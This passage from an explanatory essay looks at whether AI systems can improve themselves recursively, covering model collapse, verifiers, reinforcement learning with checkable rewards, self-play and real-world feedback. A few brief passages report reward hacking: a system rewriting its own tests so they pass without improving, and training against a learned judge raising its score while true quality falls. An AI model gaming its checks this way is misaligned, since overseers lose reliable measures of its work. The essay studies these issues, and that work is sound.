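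H(Q) is the entropy (unpredictability) of the old model's output, which the new model can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far *R* is from *Q* and is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible result of training is therefore an exact copy. If the old model answers a question correctly 70 per cent of the time, so will a perfect copy. In practice the new model will differ somewhat from the old one because samples are finite and training is imperfect, but nothing makes these differences more likely to be improvements. Zenil and colleagues conclude that closed-loop distribution matching (training each model to reproduce the output of the last) does not by itself improve anything.

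They then work out how much outside data would correct the loop. In their simplest model, each generation is a mixture of an outside distribution *P* and the previous generation:

Q(next) = αP + (1 − α)Q

If outside data make up a share α of the training mixture, each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α, so a constant share shrinks the error exponentially towards zero. The error can also disappear when the share falls over time, but only if the shares would add up to infinity over endless rounds. If outside data make up a half of the first mixture, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on, only 1 per cent of the error is left after 99 rounds, when the latest mixture is only 1 per cent outside data. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, about half of the original error remains for ever. With finite samples, the amount of data must also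 grow fast enough to keep random sampling errors small relative to the correction.

This is weaker than the claim usually attributed to Zenil. According to Chen and colleagues, Zenil's paper says that a loop degenerates whenever the outside share tends to zero, but the current version of the paper rejects that claim as too strong.

The argument's main assumption is that the new model imitates everything the old one writes. But developers usually choose the questions, discard bad answers and keep the best of several attempts, so the training target is no longer *Q*. Zenil and colleagues accept this but reply that the selection is part of the learning system and that any improvement should be attributed to it. They also say that their equations isolate mechanisms and do not simulate the training of a leading model.

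Some kinds of selection need no outside information. Chen and colleagues describe a method in which developers set how random a model's choices are, cut off unlikely tokens, let the model write code and then train it on the results. The model gets better at writing code even though no program checks its output. One possible explanation is sharpening, in which likely answers become more likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40 per cent of the time and each of three wrong answers 20 per cent of the time. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 raises the right answer, which was already the most likely, to 57 per cent. If a wrong answer had been the most likely, at 40 per cent, the same procedure would have cut the right answer from 20 per cent to 14. The effect ends once the model always gives its most likely answer.

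Zenil and colleagues also ran an experiment with 48 hidden rules, each of which produced a sequence of zeros and ones. A program received the first eight digits of a sequence and then added to its evidence over 14 rounds. When it added its own predictions, its accuracy on later digits ended at 54 per cent, little better than guessing, and it identified only one of the 48 rules. When an outside source supplied the true value of a randomly chosen digit each round, accuracy reached 99 per cent and the program identified 42 rules. When the program chose the digit that its leading candidate rules left most uncertain, it identified all 48. In every condition, the program's chosen rule fitted its accumulated evidence perfectly, so the fit did not show whether it was learning. The experiment was small, though, and the outside source supplied true data, which is more than a verifier does when it accepts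 or rejects a proposal.

### How repeated copying loses information

With finite samples, repeated copying can make a model worse. A simple example starts with a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1. Each round draws 100 values from the current curve and fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which chooses the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because a sample always lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, this variance comes out 1 per cent too low on average. The next round starts from the smaller variance and loses another 1 per cent on average, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent of the original. The centre of the curve also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

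Rare outputs can vanish. If a model produces a particular output one time in 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that a sample of 1,000 outputs won't contain it. A new model that copies the frequencies in such a sample gives that output a probability of zero, and later models trained the same way never produce it. Zenil and colleagues prove more generally that if each generation copies the category frequencies in a sample of *N* outputs, the chance that two random outputs belong to different categories falls by a fraction 1/*N* per generation, on average.

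This loss of variety and accuracy is called model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the experiments, models that trained recursively on their own output lost the rare cases in the tails of the distribution and degenerated. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes a finding by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, also from 2024, that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can cause a form of collapse in which larger training sets stop bringing gains.

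Another 2024 paper, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that the damage comes from replacing the original data. If developers keep these data and add each generation's output to them, the error stays bounded. For example, a developer could fit a normal distribution to 100 real values, then in each round add 100 synthetic values drawn from the latest fit and refit the curve to the whole pool. Each new batch is a smaller share of the pool than the last, so the expected loss of variance falls from 1 per cent in the first fit to 0.25 per cent in the second and 0.11 per cent in the third. After 100 fits, the expected variance is still 98.4 per cent of the original, although the real values make up only 1 per cent of the pool.

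But the synthetic values haven't helped either. The original 100 values alone gave 99 per cent of the true variance, slightly better than the pool of 10,000, while 10,000 real values would have given 99.99 per cent. So the reply is compatible with Dohmatob's finding, because accumulation can keep the error from growing even if extra synthetic data do nothing to reduce it.

A 2025 paper by Fu, Wang and colleagues, cited in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), offers a proof that self-verification also prevents collapse in recursive synthetic training. Chen and colleagues judged in July 2026 that purely closed loops degrade but that no practical system has to be one. They add that nobody has established how little outside information is enough. Collapse is therefore a risk that a competent laboratory can manage, and the sceptics' case depends more on the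 argument about copying, because a model that avoids collapse may still fail to improve.

### What a verifier adds

Filtering a model's answers with a verifier can make the training data more accurate than the model's raw output. Suppose a model answers hard questions correctly 20 per cent of the time, and a verifier passes 90 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier passes 18 of the 20 right ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so 69 per cent of the remaining answers are right. A second, independent check with the same error rates leaves about 16 right answers and 1 wrong one, which raises the share to 95 per cent.

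The general rule is

odds after checking = odds before × (pass rate of right answers ÷ pass rate of wrong answers)

The odds that an answer is right start at 1 to 4. Right answers pass the check nine times as often as wrong ones, so among the answers that pass, the odds rise to 9 to 4 after one check and 81 to 4 after two. Like another witness in the coin example, each check adds information about which answers are right that the answers themselves did not contain, so a new model trained on the filtered set can surpass the old one.

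The calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the model gives a wrong answer because it has learned a false fact, and the checker has learned the same false fact, the checker will pass the answer as readily as a right one. Suppose that half of the model's wrong answers come from shared errors like this, which the checker passes 90 per cent of the time, and that the rest are slips that it passes 10 per cent of the time:

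| Share of right answers | No shared errors | Half of wrong answers from shared errors | All wrong answers from shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After one check | 69% | 31% | 20% |
| After two checks | 95% | 33% | 20% |

In the middle column, further checks remove the remaining slips but can never raise the share above a third. After two checks, about 99 per cent of the wrong answers that remain come from shared errors, and a new model trained on these data will repeat those errors more consistently than the old one did.

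There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's reward during training depended on its own confidence. Confident mistakes were rewarded too much, so training reinforced the errors the model was surest of. Chen and colleagues also describe models that write unit tests (short programs that check other code) for their own code. When the code is wrong, the tests tend to contain the same mistake.

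Even when a different model judges the output, it may have learned from much the same text as the model that produced it. Zenil and colleagues gave sequences of digits to 26 language models and examined how their predictions departed from any mixture of simple rules. These departures had an average correlation of 0.47 between models of the same family and 0.29 between models of different families. They call the comparison exploratory because they chose it after another test had found no difference between families. Taken at face value, it suggests that a judge from another company is more independent than one from the same family, but not fully independent.

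### When a model can check itself

A model can also be its own checker if it is better at recognising a right answer than at producing one. One way to measure this difference, which researchers call the generation-verification gap, is to have the model filter its own answers and see how much the share of right ones rises. If the checker in the first example had been the model itself, the gap would have been 49 percentage points (from 20% to 69%).

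How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the task. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them together to check is easy. But a model that hasn't learned who was mayor of a small town in 1911 can't produce the name or recognise it as correct.

A useful gap seems to exist in some subjects. Chen and colleagues' Self-Verified Distillation begins with questions that have no answers attached. The model writes several solutions, checks them when prompted, and trains on those it accepts. Its results improved in mathematics, science and programming without outside tools or a teacher. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, since checking is a further computation on what the model already contains.

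Models do much worse when they only reread an answer and try to improve it. An influential study by Jie Huang and colleagues, cited by both Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, found that models mostly could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. Without such feedback, models correct themselves better when they can check the answer against an explicit requirement than when the reasoning is open-ended. Zhang and colleagues also cite work in which models often failed to fix a mistake even after someone had shown them where it was.

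Repeating the process doesn't overcome this. Self-Refine, an early method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, stopped improving them after a few rounds. In a later experiment, the Mirror Loop, models from three companies criticised their own work for ten rounds on four kinds of task. According to Chen and colleagues, the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent over those rounds, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round was enough to make them add new information again. Similarly, a study of literary translation with nine models found that revision improved fluency and style more reliably than faithfulness to the original.

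One reason the gains fade is that training narrows the gap between the model's raw output and its filtered output. In the middle column of the table, filtering initially raised the share of right answers from 20 to 31 per cent. If a new model learns to produce exactly this filtered mixture, the same checker can raise its share only from 31 to 33 per cent, because most of the remaining mistakes are ones the checker accepts. Further training against an imperfect learned judge can even reverse the gains. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in which the true quality of a model's output rose at first as training increased the judge's score, then fell as the score kept rising.

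Training can fail even with an accurate verifier. Chen and colleagues report a programming study in which the reward depended only on whether the code was correct. The success rate rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes to nearly zero, and standard methods for keeping a model close to its earlier state did not prevent this. When a model also sets its own problems, the part that proposes them tends to settle on a narrow range that earns rewards, which leaves the part that solves them with little new to practise on.

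In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank verifiers, with proof checkers at the top, followed by tests that run code, learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence. They found that self-improvement has generally been strongest where the verifier was strongest, though they call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. The pattern suggests that a loop with a fixed verifier improves in a spurt that ends when the only errors left are ones the verifier can't detect. After that, the loop needs a better verifier to keep improving.

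### Who supplies the verifier

So far, people have supplied most of the standards for judging a model's output, including the rules of chess, the logic inside proof checkers and most of the tests for code. These standards still build in human knowledge, but they limit a model much less than human answers do. A model that imitates chess players will find it hard to get far beyond them, but the rules of chess fit on a page and let a program score any number of games, including games better than any that people have played. In such cases people define success, and even a short definition can have consequences that they never worked out.

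Zenil and colleagues think the difficulty begins when the definition of the task has to change. Chess is a bounded task defined by the result of the game, but an intelligence explosion would require systems to take on new goals and revise the tests they use to judge themselves. A system that can rewrite its own tests may make them easier to pass without getting any better. The tests must therefore depend on something the system doesn't control, such as a proof checker or an experiment. This doesn't have to involve a person, because an autonomous system could constantly run experiments and be corrected by the results.

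Several research groups are trying to improve the verifier along with the model. One method trains a model specifically to verify, and another changes the evaluation criteria as the agents improve. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether such methods solve the problem of shared errors or only move it into the new verifier.

They also point to a failure that a better verifier would not fix, where a loop keeps giving correct answers to a question that is no longer worth asking. A model's ability to judge whether proposed research is sound can be tested. On SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 research proposals with scores from human reviewers, twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic. Testing whether a model can come up with the right question is harder.

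The most encouraging case Chen and colleagues found is A-Evolve-Training, the system that ran four rounds of training experiments on a language model. Its internal score kept reaching new highs while its results on an external measure did not improve. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate model. It had corrected its own verifier, but people had set the objective, and it needed the external measure to find the fault.

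## Whether training on checkable tasks goes beyond human knowledge

A language model has its best chance of going beyond what it learned from human writing in mathematics and programming, where a program can check and reward correct answers that nobody has written down. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has greatly raised scores in both subjects, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only helps it find on the first try answers it could already have found given enough tries.

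### How the reward changes a model

In GRPO, a widely used version of the method, a model makes several attempts at one problem. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then works out the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. Training makes the text of the successes more likely and the text of the failures less likely, in proportion to these advantages, without anyone having to show the model a correct solution.

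If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the reward does not change the weights. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a blind spot of the method. When a model has a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt, 85 per cent of its groups of eight contain no success. If it never produces a right answer to a problem, it learns nothing from that problem, even though it has the most to learn from problems of this kind.

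Researchers measure what a model can reach with luck by letting it try many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts has a 0.6 per cent chance (0.98²⁵⁶) of failing 256 times in a row, so its pass@256 is 99.4 per cent. Pass@k for a set of problems is the average across them, and it can fall while pass@1 rises. For example, a base model might solve one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. If training raises the first rate to 90 per cent and cuts the second to zero, pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent, but pass@256 falls from almost 100 to 50 per cent.

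### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most of the models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

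A base model could reach some right answers by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its rarest successes. They found at least one attempt with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 school-mathematics questions that the model had solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. They also found that the base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the training makes a model more likely to produce reasoning it could already produce, which is the sharpening described earlier with a checker added. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar view from a model's internals, where training changed the final output but did not reshape the representations of arithmetic errors.

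On this reading, training on checkable tasks yields one large gain and then no more. Much of that gain may still remain, though. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and all left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

They did find one way to extend a model's range, called distillation, which trains it on a stronger model's worked solutions. This helps a small model catch up, but it can't help the strongest model in the world, which has no stronger model to learn from.

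### Longer training and harder problems

The first replies attributed this limit to how the models were trained. ProRL, a 2025 project at NVIDIA, continued reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps and reported that the model could then solve problems the base model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it made. But its progress levelled off after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attributed the plateau to too little exploration and raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. It argues that when a model makes only a few attempts, an update can lower the probability of right answers that didn't appear among them, and that more attempts reduce this risk.

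The model started improving again, but slowly. Its mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 63.0 and its programming score from 52.0 to 54.2, which took 20 million attempts and 174 hours on 64 high-end chips. With equal computing power, the advantage over continuing ProRL averaged a third of a percentage point. Liu and colleagues call the gain modest but statistically significant. It shows that the plateau wasn't a hard limit, though returns seem to be diminishing steeply. Because the comparison uses single-attempt scores, it can't show whether the model learned to solve problems it previously couldn't solve even with repeated attempts.

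In a different reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept Yue and colleagues' measurements but dispute what they imply. They point out that one success in eight attempts suggests a success rate of about 12.5 per cent, at which pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 100 per cent. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but cannot noticeably raise pass@256. It can also make the model's answers less varied, so that the model stops solving other problems it used to solve occasionally. Most ordinary training is on problems like this.

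They followed a 7-billion-parameter model through 20 passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, and pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues restricted training to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Their training method penalises wrong answers even when every attempt fails, so it can push the model away from its usual mistakes and towards answers it hasn't tried.

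They then built a method that concentrates on such problems. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), it raised pass@256 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, whereas standard GRPO lowered it to 46.7. The examination has 30 questions, so the gain over the base model is three questions. On two larger benchmarks, the method matched the base model or beat it by 0.2 points. Most of its benefit seems to come from preserving what the model could already do. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) says the same of its own protective method, and adds that becoming able to solve new problems still takes something else, such as distillation, search, tools or a graded sequence of exercises.

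Cai and colleagues combined a graded sequence of problems with a little distillation. They sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed, picked 20 near the edge of its ability, and trained it on a teacher's solutions to those before returning to reinforcement learning. After three rounds with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5. This wasn't a closed loop, because the teacher supplied outside information, but the amount was tiny. The result suggests that a model may need very little help to get past a limit it can't get past alone.

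### When sharpening becomes discovery

The difference between making a known answer more likely and reaching a new one is less clear on long problems, though both sides treat the two as distinct. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a "multiplicative barrier" in which each step of a solution can go wrong, so the chance of getting them all right falls exponentially with the number of steps.

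If a problem has 100 steps and mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time solves the whole problem about once in 38,000 attempts. Its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is below 1 per cent. If practice on short problems raises its accuracy per step to 99 per cent, it solves the whole problem 37 per cent of the time. In practice, the model can now do something it couldn't do before, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

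By the same arithmetic, extra attempts are a poor substitute for a better model. If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, ten times as many attempts let it reach solutions that are only 22 steps longer. Raising its accuracy to 99 per cent makes the reachable solutions about ten times as long. If checkable training keeps cutting the error rate per step, it could sustain large gains in the length of tasks that a model can complete, without any creative leap. But it would eventually run into problems that require a step the model never takes.

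A separate dispute is whether models can learn to combine known steps in new ways. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model individual functions that transform strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model learned to handle combinations it hadn't seen, including longer chains than any it had practised, which Yuan and colleagues count as a new skill. Ordinary training on correct solutions did not produce the same ability.

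*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an invented arithmetic of eleven numbers with scrambled names, so that the model couldn't rely on its earlier training. In some problems it had to find the result of several operations on a given number, and in others it had to find the starting number from the result. One copy of the model learned only to reason forwards, another only backwards, and a third learned both but chose between them at random. All three got about 80 per cent on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the forward-only model stalled at around 60 per cent and the backward-only model at around 50. The model trained on both methods passed 95 per cent, because it had learned which method suits which problem.

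No run produced a method that the model hadn't been taught. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore think that reinforcement learning mostly selects and improves strategies, and they treat better chaining as improvement. Much of their disagreement with Yuan and colleagues is about what counts as a new skill. Their other result matters more for a self-improvement loop. Strategies improved only when the training problems were harder than the earlier ones, so such a loop would need a supply of ever harder problems.

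Combining existing problems is one easy way to get new ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that the answer to the first becomes a quantity in the second, and a program can still check the final answer. Training on such pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 per cent and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58 to 78. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a number puzzle in which the player must build an expression that equals a target. The trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and puzzles that needed expressions of a different shape, though some deeply nested shapes stayed difficult.

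Models that have practised skills separately often fail to combine them. The models in *OMEGA* (2025) learned pairs of mathematical skills well, with accuracy often above 69 per cent on each, but mostly failed at problems that needed both. On problems that needed a different kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3 per cent on chains of four string functions, because right answers were too rare to reinforce. Training first on supervised examples of combined functions raised accuracy to about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning generalises to unseen combinations when supervised examples have first taught the model the separate parts.

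Yue and colleagues' finding seems to hold for ordinary training on small open models, but not as a general law. Models can solve a wider range of problems when training concentrates on problems just out of reach, makes them practise combining skills, or includes a few worked examples. The evidence that they learn wholly new strategies is much weaker. Nearly all of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and training budgets that a university could afford, so they provide little evidence about what the leading laboratories get from far longer runs.

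### Why self-play worked for board games

AlphaZero is the standard example of a system that went beyond human knowledge without learning from human games. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in about nine hours and became stronger than the best existing chess program.

Three features of board games made this possible. The rules are exact, so a computer can tell which moves are legal. Every game ends in a win, loss or draw. Simulating a game takes very little computation, so the system could learn from millions of them. AlphaZero also looked ahead through many possible continuations before each move, which led to better moves than the network's first guess. It then trained the network to choose those better moves without looking ahead.

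Self-play also solved the problem of the missing reward. A beginner that plays a copy of itself wins about as often as it loses, so there are always successes to reinforce, and its opponent improves as fast as it does. But a hard mathematical problem doesn't get easier to match a weak model, and the model can fail at it a million times without learning anything.

Self-play for language models is meant to restore this balance by having a model set its own problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, a model invents small programming tasks, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output. A computer checks each answer by running the program. The model earns one reward for setting tasks that it can solve sometimes but not always, and another for solving them. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on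 programming and mathematics benchmarks by about 10 points without any human-written problems. Larger models gained more. However, all of the models had already been trained on large amounts of human code and mathematics, so removing human-written problems left most of their human-derived knowledge in place.

*R-Zero* (2025), by Huang, Yu and colleagues, also did without an exact checker. One copy of a model sets mathematics problems and another solves them, and the most common answer among several attempts counts as correct. A 4-billion-parameter model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks over three rounds, most of it in the first. As the problems got harder, the accuracy of the majority answers fell from 79 to 63 per cent, so the solver was learning from a growing share of wrong answers, which further self-play could not expose. AlphaZero avoided this problem because the rules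 of chess determine the result of a game correctly at every level of play.

### Results that are new to mathematicians

Open problems can show whether a model has gone beyond human knowledge, which benchmarks can't do because people usually know the answers. Hundreds of them come from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and his problems have become a popular test for AI systems.

The first big claim was wrong, though the model had done a useful literature search. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found existing solutions in published papers he hadn't known about.

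A better case came in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 728 with little human help. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that the result was new as far as anyone knew, but noted that people had proved similar results by similar methods. The original problem was also loosely worded, so mathematicians had to work out what Erdős probably meant before they could say the systems had solved it.

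In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, so those results remain unconfirmed until mathematicians have checked them. Even a Lean proof guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to check that the statement matches the original question and that nobody had already proved it.

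A correct proof of an open problem is a new result, and a few confirmed cases are enough to refute the claim that a model can only return what people have already written. Such results are consistent with the data-processing inequality, since the answers followed from known mathematics, though no person had worked them out. A new method is rarer and harder to recognise, because its value lies in the other problems it later helps to solve. Problem 728 seems to be a new result reached by a familiar method, as one would expect from a system that has become very good at selecting and combining known strategies. Mathematicians may need years to find out whether any of the 722 manuscripts contains a new method.

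Erdős problems can't test whether a model can come up with new research questions, because Erdős already posed the questions. Mathematicians value a question for what it leads to, and no checker can score that when the question is first asked. A laboratory that wants its models to choose research directions has the same problem.

New results are valuable for self-improvement even when the methods are old. A verified proof of a new result is correct text that is not in the human record, and the next model can train on it. Models can therefore keep adding to the training data in mathematics until they run out of new problems they can solve.

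### Tasks without a checker

Most work has no answer key, so it matters a great deal whether skills learned from checkable tasks carry over to other work. Some do carry over to other subjects. The model in *R-Zero* practised only mathematics, and its scores on general reasoning benchmarks rose by about 7.5 points, but those benchmarks have answer keys too. Yuan and colleagues found that practice at combining string functions also helped with a different puzzle, provided the model already knew the puzzle's basic operations. The skill of combining operations therefore seems to transfer, but the model has to learn the operations themselves from another source, which for most subjects means human text.

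*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on composed tasks improves the individual skills involved, but that training on individual skills may not be enough for composed tasks. For example, an assistant may have to search a database, look up the weather and change a calendar entry. Each step is easy to learn by itself, but using the result of one to decide on the next is hard. The paper recommends training on whole multi-step tasks with a checkable outcome. Software has many such tasks, but management and medicine have far fewer.

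The lack of an automatic checker makes it harder both to select a model's correct answers and to train it to give them more often. With a checker, a model that is right 2 per cent of the time can make 256 attempts and keep one that passes. Without a checker, only one attempt counts, so raising the model's success rate on the first try would be much more useful, but there is no automatic reward to train it with. A model may have read about a good way to handle a difficult negotiation, and may even describe it in one answer out of fifty, without ever learning that this was the answer to give.

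In mathematics and programming, the human prior is therefore mostly a starting point. Training can teach a model to reliably solve problems it rarely solved before and to extend short chains of reasoning into long ones, and the verified results add to human knowledge. The prior is much closer to a limit on tasks where judging an answer requires human taste or a long wait for the consequences. AI research involves both kinds of work. Code and faster training runs can be checked within hours, so an AI system can improve at them without better human examples. Choosing which problem to work on is the second kind. It may be only a small part of the work, as Anthropic estimates, but a laboratory that runs experiments ten times faster loses more by picking the wrong ones.

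## Feedback from the real world

The sceptics' second premise is that language models have too few connections to the world to supply a self-improvement loop with new information, and that most of these connections are too slow. They often say that the models lack "grounding", a word with at least three meanings.

### Three meanings of grounding

Grounding can mean a connection between words and perception. Someone who has bitten into a lemon, for example, knows something about the word "sour" that no dictionary contains. It can also mean a predictive model of the physical world, which lets a system predict that a glass will break if someone drops it. Or it can mean feedback on whether an action worked.

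A system can have one of these without the others. AlphaZero never saw a chessboard and knew nothing about physics, yet it went far beyond human players because it learned the result of every game. A robot with perfect eyesight and a good knowledge of physics might design bridges without ever finding out which of them fell down, and it would repeat every mistake it couldn't detect from that knowledge. The argument about growth therefore needs only the third meaning, because a self-improvement loop slows down when the system lacks information about whether its changes help.

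Perception and prediction still affect how much a system learns from each result. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) distinguishes learning by observation from learning by action. Observation works well with huge datasets, but a system that only observes struggles to tell causes from correlations and has no way to decide which data it needs next. A system that learns by action can discover new solutions, but it often needs an enormous number of trials and a clear measure of success. The paper proposes combining the two, because a system that can predict the consequences of its actions can reject most bad options without trying them. But errors in the system's model lead to errors in its predictions, and the system can't find what the model gets wrong by consulting the same model again.

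### What the sceptics claim about language models

The best-known case for real-world feedback is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), which objects to rewards based on "human prejudgement". For example, an expert might judge a cake recipe by reading it, before anyone has baked the cake. A model that learns from such judgements can't discover a recipe whose merits the expert fails to see. Silver and Sutton would rather have someone eat the cake and report how it tasted. This feedback still comes from a person, but it is based on the result instead of a guess about it.

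Silver and Sutton imagine training a model on human thought from earlier periods. Trained on texts from 5,000 years ago, it might explain a physical event as the work of spirits, and on texts from 300 years ago, by Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by testing their ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton conclude that without such tests, even a sophisticated agent becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

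This criticizes how developers train language models and leaves open what the same models could do with different training. Silver and Sutton think today's technology is already a good enough foundation, given the right algorithms. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Another is a coding agent that runs its program and gets the result back. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards already does part of what they call for.

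Yann LeCun goes further. He told an audience in April that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He wants to build world models, which predict the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. LeCun won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He also has a financial stake in the question, because he now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative to language models.

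LeCun accepts that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), but he doesn't accept that they will lead to real intelligence. In Paris in September, he repeated that they are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*). He doesn't expect his own approach to succeed quickly either. He told the Brown University audience that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path.

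These claims are about how far language models can go, and they offer little evidence about how fast AI research can improve them. A model that would be helpless in a kitchen may still find faster training code, because code is a sequence of symbols. LeCun's point about predicting consequences is more relevant, since an agent that predicts badly will waste experiments. In software, however, the agent can usually run the program and look at the result. Developers can also train it to predict results, as the *Absolute Zero* project did with small programs. LeCun's argument is much stronger where trying something out is slow, expensive or irreversible.

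### What has to come from outside

An AI system that kept improving across the whole economy would need at least four kinds of information that its training text doesn't contain:

| What it has to learn | Typical delay | Main cost | Can simulation replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of physical experiments | Hours to years | Equipment, materials, staff | Partly, where the physics is well understood |
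| What users want | Seconds to months | A product that people use | Partly, for typical users |
| Long-run outcomes | Years to decades | Waiting, and the damage if things go wrong | Hardly at all |
| Tacit practice in firms | Months to years | The time of scarce experts | Only once somebody has recorded it |

Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent looking for a stronger material could learn partly from a simulator that calculates tensile strength. But they expect new drugs to still need real-world trials, and they say the time such trials take may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

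Users respond much faster, but only to products they already have. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay sceptical of rapid take-off, argues that deployment shows developers where a model does well or badly in real use and gives them data for making the improvements customers want. A language model can simulate a user, but it will make the same mistakes about people as the model being trained.

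Feedback from long-run outcomes is the hardest to replace. Transformer asks how anyone could train an AI to run a company successfully for decades when people can't predict how to do it themselves. Starting a thousand companies at once would produce more evidence, but no sooner. Developers could reward early signs of success, such as first-year growth, but the model might then learn to produce those signs at the expense of later success.

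Tacit practice is what skilled people do but cannot fully describe. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, gave the publication Transformer the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. He imagined every employee wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering the AI's questions. Reed suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that they would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data.

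A fairly small amount of waiting can cancel most of the benefit of faster research. If 20 per cent of a research cycle goes on waiting for outside results and AI makes everything else 100 times as fast, the new cycle takes

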